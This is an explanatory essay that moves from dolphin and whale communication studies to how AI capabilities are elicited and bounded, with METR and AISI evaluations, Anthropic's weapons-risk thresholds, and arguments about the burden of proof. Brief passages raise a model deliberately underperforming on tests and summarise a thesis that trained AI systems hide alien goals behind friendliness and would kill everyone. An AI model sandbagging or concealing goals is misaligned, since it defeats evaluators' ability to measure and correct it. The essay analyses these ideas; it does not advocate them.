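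That doesn't tell us much about how intelligent dolphins are, because Peter lacked a human throat, and a clever animal could easily fail to learn English. ShARC's *Brilliant animals* quotes a 1978 passage in which Lilly himself wrote as if the failure were ours. A better test would let dolphins communicate in their own way and give them something worth saying.

### Doris and Buzz

The psychologist Jarvis Bastian designed such a test in 1964. He put a female dolphin, Doris, and a male, Buzz, on opposite sides of a divided tank. Doris could see whether a light was steady or flashing. Buzz couldn't see the light, but he had to press the correct one of two paddles before either of them got a fish. If dolphins had anything like a language, Doris could tell him what she saw.

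According to LeVasseur, in *Dolphin Mental Abilities*, the pair were succeeding about 90 per cent of the time by May 1965, after thousands of trials. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Information about the light was clearly crossing the barrier, and recordings suggested that Doris's pulsed sounds carried it.

But there are two possible explanations for this. Doris may have been telling Buzz about the light. Or she may have got into the habit of making one sound when it flashed and another when it didn't, because doing so brought her fish, while Buzz separately learned which paddle brought a reward after each sound. Both explanations predict 90 per cent, so we can't use that figure to choose between them.

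The two explanations predict different results if you change the task. Fitch (2019), in *Animal cognition and the evolution of human language*, reports that the pair failed completely when the researchers reversed their roles, and that the dolphins needed retraining from scratch when the researchers changed which signal went with which paddle. Two people using words would have coped with either change in minutes. Bastian and his colleague William Evans also said that Doris kept signalling after the barrier was removed, and even when Buzz wasn't there. They thought the dolphins had in effect "trained themselves".

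LeVasseur, who thinks dolphins may well have a language, disputes much of this. He says the researchers never finished the role reversal, drew the barrier back only partly, and don't report in their papers that they ever took Buzz away. He also objects that Doris and Buzz were only about three and four years old when training began and had spent a year in captivity, so they might not have learned a dolphin language properly.

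That last objection is a reasonable excuse for a failed test, because someone can check it by repeating the experiment with adults. Soviet researchers did this with two adult females, Jenny and Kora, using balls of different sizes instead of the light. According to LeVasseur, the dolphins worked together 83 per cent of the time in the first session, and in 90 per cent of those cases they chose the same target. They also exchanged roles. Cooperation then declined, and in the last three sessions the exchange of information stopped. LeVasseur attributes this to Jenny's dominance over Kora.

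One good session from one pair is weak evidence for a dolphin language, but it makes Bastian's negative result less decisive than it looks in Fitch's summary. More recently, *Evidence that bottlenose dolphins can communicate with vocal signals* reported that dolphins use sounds to coordinate a joint task. This is easier than describing a light that your partner can't see, because the dolphins only need to signal when to act.

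### What dolphins know

Melba and David Caldwell, who recorded dolphins for years, found a simpler explanation for many of the whistles. According to their account in *How Animals Communicate*, each dolphin normally has its own "signature" whistle, which lets the others identify and locate it. Another dolphin can recognise the caller from half a second of the whistle. The Caldwells found no evidence of a true language, and thought the tapes sounded complicated partly because nobody could tell which of several animals was whistling.

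Meanwhile Louis Herman, in Honolulu, turned from studying what dolphins could say to testing what they could understand. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) describes the results. Herman and his colleagues invented two small languages, one made of arm gestures for a dolphin called Akeakamai and one of electronic sounds for another called Phoenix. Both dolphins learned to follow new sentences of up to five words and could tell "take the ball to the hoop" from "take the hoop to the ball".

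Herman also wanted to know whether the gestures stood for things or only triggered actions. He taught Akeakamai to answer questions about whether an object was in her tank by pressing one paddle for yes and another for no. With one object in the tank, she correctly answered 92 per cent of 36 questions about that object and 94 per cent of 18 questions about absent objects. She was right 50 times out of 54, and random pressing would do that well about once in 50 billion attempts. With three objects in the tank, her scores fell to 72 and 78 per cent.

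When a trainer told a dolphin to do something impossible, such as carry a tank window to a surfboard, the dolphin usually stayed where it was and stared at the trainer. It never tried to move the window.

Dolphins therefore turned out to be much cleverer than their signals suggest. Fitch argues that animals normally know more than they can communicate. Honeybees, for example, remember the colours of flowers for days, but they can use their dance to tell other bees only where the flowers are. The lack of a dolphin language is good evidence against Lilly's claims about language but poor evidence against intelligence, because we should expect an intelligent animal without a language to communicate just as little of what it knows.

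So Lilly was partly right. Dolphins have good memories, understand symbols and follow simple grammar. But *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* warns that following such rules is only a simple form of syntax, and Herman's experiments showed no sign of philosophy or oral history. Lilly's defenders can still say that dolphins discuss philosophy only in the open sea when no one is recording, but they would then have to explain why dolphins don't do it when they are being recorded.

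### Listening to sperm whales

Sperm whales are now the best candidates for something like Lilly's hidden conversation. They exchange codas, which are short patterns of clicks, and their families belong to clans with different dialects. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) describes two channels that might carry information, the rhythm of the clicks and the mixture of frequencies within each click. The frequency channel contains patterns that resemble vowels. But individual callers may be hard to tell apart, since one common pattern, two single clicks followed by three quick ones, did not reliably distinguish whales of the same family.

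*Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026), a study by two independent researchers, analysed 1,952 codas and found that the sound of the clicks helps predict the form of a whole coda, beyond what timing alone can do. It also found that knowing the last two codas, rather than only the last one, helps predict the next. A prediction test can find this kind of structure in apparent static. A conversation would have such structure, but so would birdsong or a drum solo.

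Researchers still don't know what the codas mean, if they mean anything beyond identity and clan. But whale researchers have kept the question open to evidence, which Lilly did not do in his later books. A good result would be if someone wrote down what a particular coda means, played it to whales that had never heard the recording, and found that they did what the translation predicts.

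## Could an AI system be more capable than its tests show?

Dolphins knew more than their signals suggested, which Herman discovered only by questioning them. AI systems have also had capabilities that earlier tests missed. A capability is something a system could do under some conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Researchers can often find out why a test missed a capability by repeating the test with one thing changed.

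### What a failure leaves open

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one word or part of a word at a time. They usually pick each piece partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Having a model generate an answer this way is called sampling. In 2020 Gwern wrote of OpenAI's GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". GPT-3 might fail even if it has the knowledge, because of a badly written prompt, too few examples in the prompt, or poor settings for the randomness.

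Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in five. A single attempt will fail 80 per cent of the time, but twenty attempts will all fail only about 1 per cent of the time. Twenty failures in a row are therefore good evidence that the model does worse than one in five *with that prompt*. They are much weaker evidence of how it would do with a better prompt, because any flaw in the prompt affected all twenty attempts.

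Gwern's word "prove" is slightly too strong even for successes, since a model may have guessed the answer or seen it during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single success or failure doesn't establish whether a model has a capacity. It borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows on a particular occasion). A child who understands that other people can have false beliefs may still fail a test of this because she misunderstood the wording. Likewise, a language model may be unable to answer such a test in the required format, yet give the right ending of its story a higher probability than the wrong one.

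If the successes are genuine, a test score is a lower bound on how well the system can do on the tested tasks, but not on everything the test's name suggests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) resemble the tasks that suit modern training methods, so they can overestimate how well a system would do on other tasks.

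### Giving a model more room

Elicitation means trying to get an AI system to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. One simple method is to let the system work for longer, but for years this rarely helped with hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that many models lost track of what they were doing or couldn't recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly just raised the cost. Since November 2025, AISI has found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

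McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect in several fields by giving six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI had released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. When a model's working notes grew too long, it summarised them and carried on. It could also submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. Each model attempted every task five times with the researchers telling it how each answer had scored, and five times with them saying only that the answer had been saved.

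| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

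The two large gains are averages over models that differed widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. The larger figure is a fair measure of ability where a verifier is available, as in formal mathematics. Even the smaller figure is a high estimate, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was correct, although the model might not have known which one was. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks but didn't change the effect of a larger budget.

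On HealthBench, the models hardly improved when they had over 600 times the usual number of tokens, but they did improve when they could submit again. The share of cases in which they reached a fixed mark rose by 14 percentage points, and they reached it within the usual budget. Little or no improvement from one kind of effort therefore doesn't rule out gains from another.

The gaps can be much larger than twelve points. Evaluators often report a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for the leading models on hacking tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. No model finished one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours,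 with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 2.5 million would have led evaluators to conclude that the models couldn't do it.

Combining models can also raise a score. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and found that the usual method, taking one answer from one model, considerably understates what the models could achieve together. But achieving this depends on sending each question to a suitable model, and how to do that in practice is still a research problem.

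Some suspicions of hidden ability turn out to be wrong. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was underestimating models because it tested them without Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model write and run software. The suspicion was reasonable and could be tested by experiment, but METR had already tried Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and found no significant difference, as a later edit acknowledged.

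### How can anyone show that a model can't do something?

Evaluators who want an upper bound on a system's ability have to rule out other explanations for its failures. They start by trying hard to draw out what the system can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* recommends looking for a system's best performance instead of its average, and letting a person step in when something irrelevant gets in the way, such as a CAPTCHA. AISI tests models at several budgets and checks whether larger budgets still let them solve harder tasks. If they do, the evaluators haven't found the upper bound.

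Evaluators can also train the model further on the task itself. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting or training a model can expose different fractions of what it can do, so an evaluator who tries only prompts may miss some of its abilities. Training also rules out the explanation that the model failed because it misunderstood what the evaluator wanted. If the model succeeds after training, the result is ambiguous, since the training may have taught it something new. If it still fails after thousands of good examples, that is much stronger evidence of a limit than any number of failed prompts. A model might also fail on purpose, but anyone who proposes this needs some evidence for it, because it is less probable at the outset that a model has an ability and is hiding it than that it simply has the ability.

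Tests can set an upper bound on a model's capability only if they include tasks that the model fails, and evaluators are running short of these. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50 per cent time horizon as "at least" 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55 (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*). In June METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper bound. It said that it would need to build more hard tasks to get one from testing alone. By November METR had also reported that the capabilities involved in AI research were becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

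METR therefore compared Mythos 5 with related models. Mythos 5 did somewhat better than its predecessor, about as the trend predicted, and a little extra information from Anthropic was consistent with this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR ran only a few tests of its own on the successor, Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks.

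An argument from trends can be quite strong. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. If one model can manage 16 hours of human work, a successor that could manage 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, would be six doublings ahead. At that rate, a single release would bring two years of progress. This could happen, but someone who suspects it should have a reason. But the argument assumes the trend will continue, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

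A known computing budget also limits how much hidden work a model could have done. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a billion tokens would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. So if a model has had only two million tokens to work with, it almost certainly hasn't done a week's hidden work. This limit applies only to that budget, and a user who paid for more tokens could get more out of the same model. AISI also expects models to need fewer tokens as they improve, and has checked the relationship between tokens and human time only for hacking and software tasks.

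Each of these arguments can be weak even if its conclusion is true. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

### Brilliant at one thing, poor at the next

An upper bound on an AI system's abilities would be easier to find if abilities came in a fixed order, because one failure on an easy task would then rule out everything harder. This works fairly well with people. An adult who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus either.

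The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI doesn't develop in this way. She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they far exceed people at some things and struggle with others, such as counting, that most adults find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop her idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They think any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary, because there are a great many possible goals and environments and no principled way to weight them. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and they consider AI the strangest we have met.

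One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is programs that label pictures. If you change a picture in a way no person would notice, such a program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have concluded that these programs never learned what a strawberry is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the programs respond consistently to features of the picture that people can't see. They add that people have blind spots too, and that we don't conclude from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

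They conclude from this that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks great ability, and that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability. An IQ score is informative about a person because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, but nobody has shown that machines' abilities follow the same pattern.

Results from November 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic announced that its new models had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that in the same month METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers,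 which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when nobody can say exactly what a good one is.

"Strange intelligence" could be used to excuse every failure, just as the properties of Sagan's dragon are used to explain away every failed test for it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this by limiting their claim to a single failure or a small range of failures. By their own definition, repeated failures across many kinds of task would still count against broad ability.

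Chilson and Schwitzgebel also suggest giving up the term "superintelligence", which seems unnecessary. To rank a brilliant mathematician who can't plan a wedding against a brilliant wedding planner who can't do mathematics, we have to decide how much each skill matters. But a system that greatly exceeded people at virtually everything, as Bostrom's definition requires, would come out ahead however we weighted the skills. They have a better case when they say that such a system is much less likely than one with superhuman strengths and lasting weaknesses.

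### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic had to make a negative claim of this kind when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to its report on Mythos 5.1, a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and again about Mythos 5.2.

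Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams used the model on two demanding scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within the allowed 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often overestimated how new an idea was and misjudged which technical details mattered.

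These results, too, are a lower bound. The teams had serious trouble with the software around the model, and Anthropic says this was not necessarily the model's fault. The exercise was also small. If one attempt in six would succeed, sixteen independent attempts would all fail about one time in 18. Each scenario had sixteen participants, but they worked in teams, so there were fewer than sixteen independent attempts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the same judgement for Mythos 5.1, drew attention to how heavily Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human labour. Such tests are hard to repeat with every new prompt and tool.

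Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, because it is only modestly better than the last model and so small a step seems unlikely to have crossed the threshold. He doubts that this argument from the trend will keep working. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

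Steady progress on individual steps could produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes whole projects. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the project 11 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Evaluators who measured the separate steps would expect this jump, but it might surprise those who looked only at finished projects. Measuring the steps wouldn't help, though, if a user discovered after the release that a second model could catch the first one's errors of judgement.

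Mowshowitz also asks what score would have crossed the threshold. This is a good question, because a negative claim about a model, like the claim about the waterfall's chess moves, needs a standard fixed in advance. If Anthropic said beforehand that, for example, two reports rated 7 out of 10 would count as crossing, then a low score would mean the claim had passed a test.

### What the stalagmite lacks

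It is much more reasonable to suspect that Mythos 5.2 can do more than its testers saw than to suspect that a stalagmite can think, and this has little to do with our failure to understand the model. We can explain how the ability might have stayed hidden, because the software might have hindered the teams or they might have had too little time to learn how to use the model. We also know that, to matter, the ability would have to raise the reports from a 3 to something that experts thought would work. And we can test for it by fixing the software, giving the teams another month and marking their reports again.

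Even before we examine a particular AI system, it is also reasonable to suspect that it is more capable than its tests show, because researchers have found such gaps in other models. By contrast, nobody has ever found a mind in a stone, and someone who claims that a stalagmite thinks can't say what it would do if we gave it more time.

That prior supports a gap of roughly the size researchers have found before, such as twelve points on an examination or 14 hours of work instead of two. It gives very little support to the idea that a model which can't yet tell a new idea from an old one is far better than people at virtually everything. For that to be true, testers must have missed enormous abilities in nearly every field, including fields where bigger budgets brought no improvement.

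## Who has to supply the evidence?

Someone who suspects hidden abilities on that scale can still say that nobody has proved they aren't there. The usual reply is that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Philosophy Now traces the term to Roman law. It suits a courtroom because a court has to reach a verdict, as *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation* points out, and so needs a threshold such as reasonable doubt. People discussing a question often only want to know how much more or less confident to be. Outside court, the phrase covers three duties: giving evidence in a debate, having evidence for what you believe, and having enough evidence for what you do.

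### Having evidence and giving it

If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody will ask for your evidence, but if a friend denies it, you can fairly ask why. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) uses this example to show how a burden can fall on one side only. It calls the duty to provide evidence in a discussion a dialectical burden. This burden is uneven because debates would never end if everybody had to defend the obvious. It can also shift to you if your friend produces a fresh dinosaur bone, which you would then have to explain.

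The duty to have good evidence for your own view, which has been called an attitudinal burden, never goes away. For example, you need good reasons to think that dinosaurs are extinct even if nobody asks for them.

How much evidence you need also depends on what you plan to do. For example, you need much better evidence to touch a wire on the assumption that it is dead than to leave it alone on the assumption that it is live. Aijaz and colleagues count this as part of the attitudinal burden, but it helps to separate the evidence needed for belief from the evidence needed for action, because we often have to act while still unsure what to believe.

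### Russell's teapot

The best-known argument about the burden of proof comes from Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952). Russell complained that religious people expect sceptics to disprove their beliefs. He imagined claiming that a china teapot was orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars, and adding that it was too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove this, but if he went on to say that it was therefore presumptuous to doubt the teapot, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

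This is hard to dispute as a point about debates. The person who brings up the teapot has to give some reason to believe in it before anyone else needs to reply.

Most readers take a further step and conclude that they should believe there is no teapot. In a letter about the teapot, Russell (1956) wrote that proving non-existence "is almost always impossible" and that he relied on the lack of positive evidence. But the lack of evidence can't be the whole reason. Nobody has seen a teapot-sized rock orbiting in the same region either, yet astronomers would be amazed if there were none, because colliding asteroids produce debris of every size. We disbelieve in the teapot because we know that people make teapots, and in 1952 nobody had put anything into orbit.

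A later version of the argument, in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, makes this clearer. Russell says there that nobody thinks the teapot "sufficiently likely to be taken into account in practice". When nobody has shown anything, we should keep our prior, which needs reasons of its own.

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, objects that denying a claim can commit you to quite a lot. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the universe, but people who disagree about God can't, because an atheist is committed to there being some other explanation of why the universe exists and is as it is. Garvey adds that the teapot comparison works only if you already find atheism plausible.

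His objection also applies outside religion. Sceptics of a system's intelligence have more to explain when the system achieves more. Someone who denies that a stalagmite thinks is in the same position as someone who denies the teapot, since believers and sceptics expect the same stone with the same shape. But a casino manager who denies that a roulette winner can predict the ball has to believe in some other explanation for the wins, such as cheating, and should have evidence for it.

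Refusing to take sides doesn't always avoid the burden either. You don't need an argument if you have never thought about the teapot, but if you insist that everyone ought to stay neutral about it, you are claiming that the evidence favours neither side. Aijaz and colleagues count that as a position that needs support. It is plainly wrong about the teapot but much more reasonable about extraterrestrial life. Skeptic's *What Would Falsify Belief in Aliens?* calls agnosticism on that question respectable, while noting that people who say aliens have already contacted us are claiming much more.

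### Possible minds and this mind

Critics of the argument from incomprehension say that the burden of proof lies with whoever asserts that a hidden mind exists. A commenter in Manheim's thread thought it lay instead with anyone who says that human minds can reach all heights of creation, and he asked why we should suppose that we have passed some special threshold.

Both can be right, because they are talking about different claims. Deutsch says people can understand anything any mind can explain. This is a sweeping claim about humans, so he needs evidence for it, and the commenter is entitled to ask. The listener who thinks a particular recording of static is the work of a superior mind needs evidence about that recording.

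The commenter's argument about human limits also gives the listener little support. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that minds beyond our comprehension are possible, and that if they are, the chance that a given stalagmite has one is one in a trillion. The overall chance that the stalagmite has such a mind is then one in two trillion. If Deutsch conceded and everyone agreed that such minds are possible, that chance would only double to one in a trillion, which is still negligible.

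In the same way, critics who win the argument about stalagmites have learned nothing about whether human understanding has limits.

### Paying for a small risk

Sometimes we should act on a possibility that we firmly disbelieve. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10,000 units of something we value, and a precaution that uses 5 units would remove the risk. The expected loss without the precaution is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units, so the precaution is worth taking even if we are 99.9 per cent sure that nothing will go wrong. It breaks even when the probability of the loss is 0.05 per cent (5 ÷ 10,000).

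If the precaution only halves the risk, it saves 5 units and costs 5, so it makes no difference whether we buy it.

People sometimes dismiss this kind of reasoning by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything you would give up. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* says it is a mistake to think that working on a risk with a probability of one in 1,000 means falling for the wager. People buy insurance against house fires that are about as unlikely.

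Theorists disagree about whether someone who proposes an action has a burden of proof. Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, quote the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who concluded that there is none when people are deliberating about what to do. That seems right for someone who is only adding an idea to a list, but a person who wants us to spend the 5 units should be able to say roughly where the 0.1 per cent came from.

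### Why nobody has to placate a stalagmite

Suppose someone tells you to leave a stalagmite an offering worth 5 units, in case it is superintelligent and easily offended. They put the chance of this at 0.1 per cent and the damage at 10,000 units. The expected damage is then 10 units, so the precaution again seems worthwhile.

The sum leaves out the possibility that the stalagmite hates offerings. Call the chance that it punishes neglect *p* and the chance that it punishes offerings *q*, with the same damage in both cases. The offering removes an expected loss of *p* × 10,000 and adds one of *q* × 10,000, so it is worth making only if

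(*p* − *q*) × 10,000 > 5

which means that *p* must exceed *q* by more than 0.05 percentage points. We know nothing about what a thinking stone would like, so we have no reason to make *p* larger than *q*. If they are equal, the offering costs 5 units and achieves nothing, however large both of them are.

With a gas leak, *p* and *q* are very different because an unreported leak sometimes causes an explosion, while calling the gas company almost never does. Extra tests on a new AI model are more like the phone call than the offering. If evaluators haven't found an upper bound on what the model can do, it might still turn out to have a dangerous ability, and it is hard to think of an ability that would make testing more dangerous than not testing. The comparison should also include the downsides of testing, such as losing whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

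*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same objection to Pascal with a "God of Atheism", who hides from the world to test our scepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him anyway. Nothing in the wager makes him less likely than Pascal's god.

A second problem is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed man stops you in the street and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people in another universe unless you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is one in a trillion, so the expected loss is one death, which is worse than losing a wallet. If you tell him the chance is only one in a thousand trillion, he can raise the number of victims to a thousand trillion. He can always make the expected loss large enough to justify paying him, unless your probability falls as fast as his threat grows. Anyone who pays him would, by the same reasoning, have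 to pay the next man who makes such a threat, and also make sacrifices for stalagmites in case they are superintelligent.

The probabilities in such stories are also too small for anyone to judge. According to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, people who have learned to think with numbers can handle a probability of one in 10,000 but mostly confuse themselves at one in a billion.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, thinks the trouble starts much earlier, with the probability estimate itself. In what he calls a Pascal's scam, someone reasons that a one in 1,000 chance of winning a billion dollars is worth up to a million dollars of effort. Szabo objects that such estimates usually rest on poor information. If the real chance were one in a million, the same prize would be worth only a thousand dollars of effort. An insurer who has seen 100 fires among 100,000 houses can say "one in 1,000" with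 some confidence, but people often use the same words when they mean that something is unlikely and they don't know how unlikely.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that we should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of artificial superintelligence within five years, and that this is enough to justify caution. A commenter answers that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the prior for any one of them is far below 1 per cent, and we would need evidence to overcome it. This would be a good argument if we knew nothing that distinguished one decade from another, but superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade in which an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis than in one picked at random from all of history.

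### Aaronson and Pinker

A claimant can accept the burden of proof by saying in advance what achievement would settle the matter. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (June 2022), Aaronson published an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker about whether the concept of superintelligence makes sense.

Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. For example, a basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than a single all-purpose power that a machine could keep gaining.

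Aaronson admitted that he had no definition. Instead he described an AI that he thought almost anyone would call superintelligent, one that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. (Einstein needed about one year and then ten more, which divided by 1,000 is about nine hours and then just under four days.) Aaronson added sped-up versions of other geniuses, including John von Neumann and Jane Austen, and said that thousands of copies could work together.

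Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, such as world politics, and that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra line in a theory doubles the number of candidates, searching a thousand times faster extends the search to theories only about ten lines longer. The need for experiments also limits how fast science can progress. Aaronson answered the point about speed by saying that he had given his AI Einstein's talent for finding short cuts before making it faster.

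The computer scientist Ernie Davis commented that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 by a factor of 1,000 would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. He therefore doubted that anyone could predict how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after 1915. This is a fair doubt about what a sped-up millennium of work would produce, but it doesn't undermine the test, because finding relativity within a week would be astonishing whatever came next.

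A month later, Pinker clarified that we could define superintelligence and even recognise it, much as we could recognise Superman if we met him. He meant that no single thing in the world corresponds to the word, and that we would almost certainly never meet a real example. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, replied that by "coherent" he meant only that we could recognise it if we saw it, so they now agreed on that. The remaining question was whether such a thing could physically exist. Aaronson proposed another standard, a being that surpasses von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He saw no reason to think that human brains, which have to fit through the birth canal, are anywhere near the physical limit.

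The exchange made progress because Pinker and Aaronson both ended up with claims that events could count against. Pinker's prediction fails if we meet a real superintelligence. Aaronson's test is harder to run, because a model that has read about relativity can't discover it, so its makers would have to train it only on texts written before 1905. The test would also leave out most of what Bostrom's definition covers, and Aaronson's other geniuses only partly fill the gap. The comparison with von Neumann is vaguer, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance.

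Stating such things early also protects people from the charge of moving the goalposts. In 2022, Aaronson listed "prove the Riemann hypothesis" and making a hit romantic comedy as examples of relatively narrow goals that someone might give an AI, so he can now say that the proof is not enough for superintelligence without seeming to make excuses. He had also expected to find out by the end of the decade whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and that question was settled years before then.

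### How fast can intelligence grow?

Many people who think that superintelligence is near expect AI systems to improve themselves at an accelerating rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) says they need to supply much more evidence. He accepts that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

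Thorstad invokes the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. It takes strong evidence to make a claim like that credible, so it is not enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out.

His prior is low partly because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, and it is now a little over 8 billion. Good ideas also tend to get harder to find. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

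The strength of these reasons depends on how similar AI research is to the cases Thorstad picks. Chemists can't make themselves cleverer by discovering a drug, but a machine that improves AI may improve the researcher too, which is why people expect the growth. Still, METR's chart of time horizons shows fast growth in the length of tasks that models can finish, which doesn't meet Thorstad's demand for evidence that intelligence itself will keep growing at an accelerating rate through several factors of ten.

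His argument is about what to believe, so someone who accepts it and gives the growth hypothesis a probability of 0.1 per cent could still think a small precaution is worthwhile.

### Are claims of AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like present methods will end up with goals very different from ours, and that once these systems are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

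Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences and none about the systems we can test. They point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we learn little from a chatbot's friendliness, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that you could be just as suspicious of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be poisoning everyone, but a poisoning plot is implausible without specific evidence for it.

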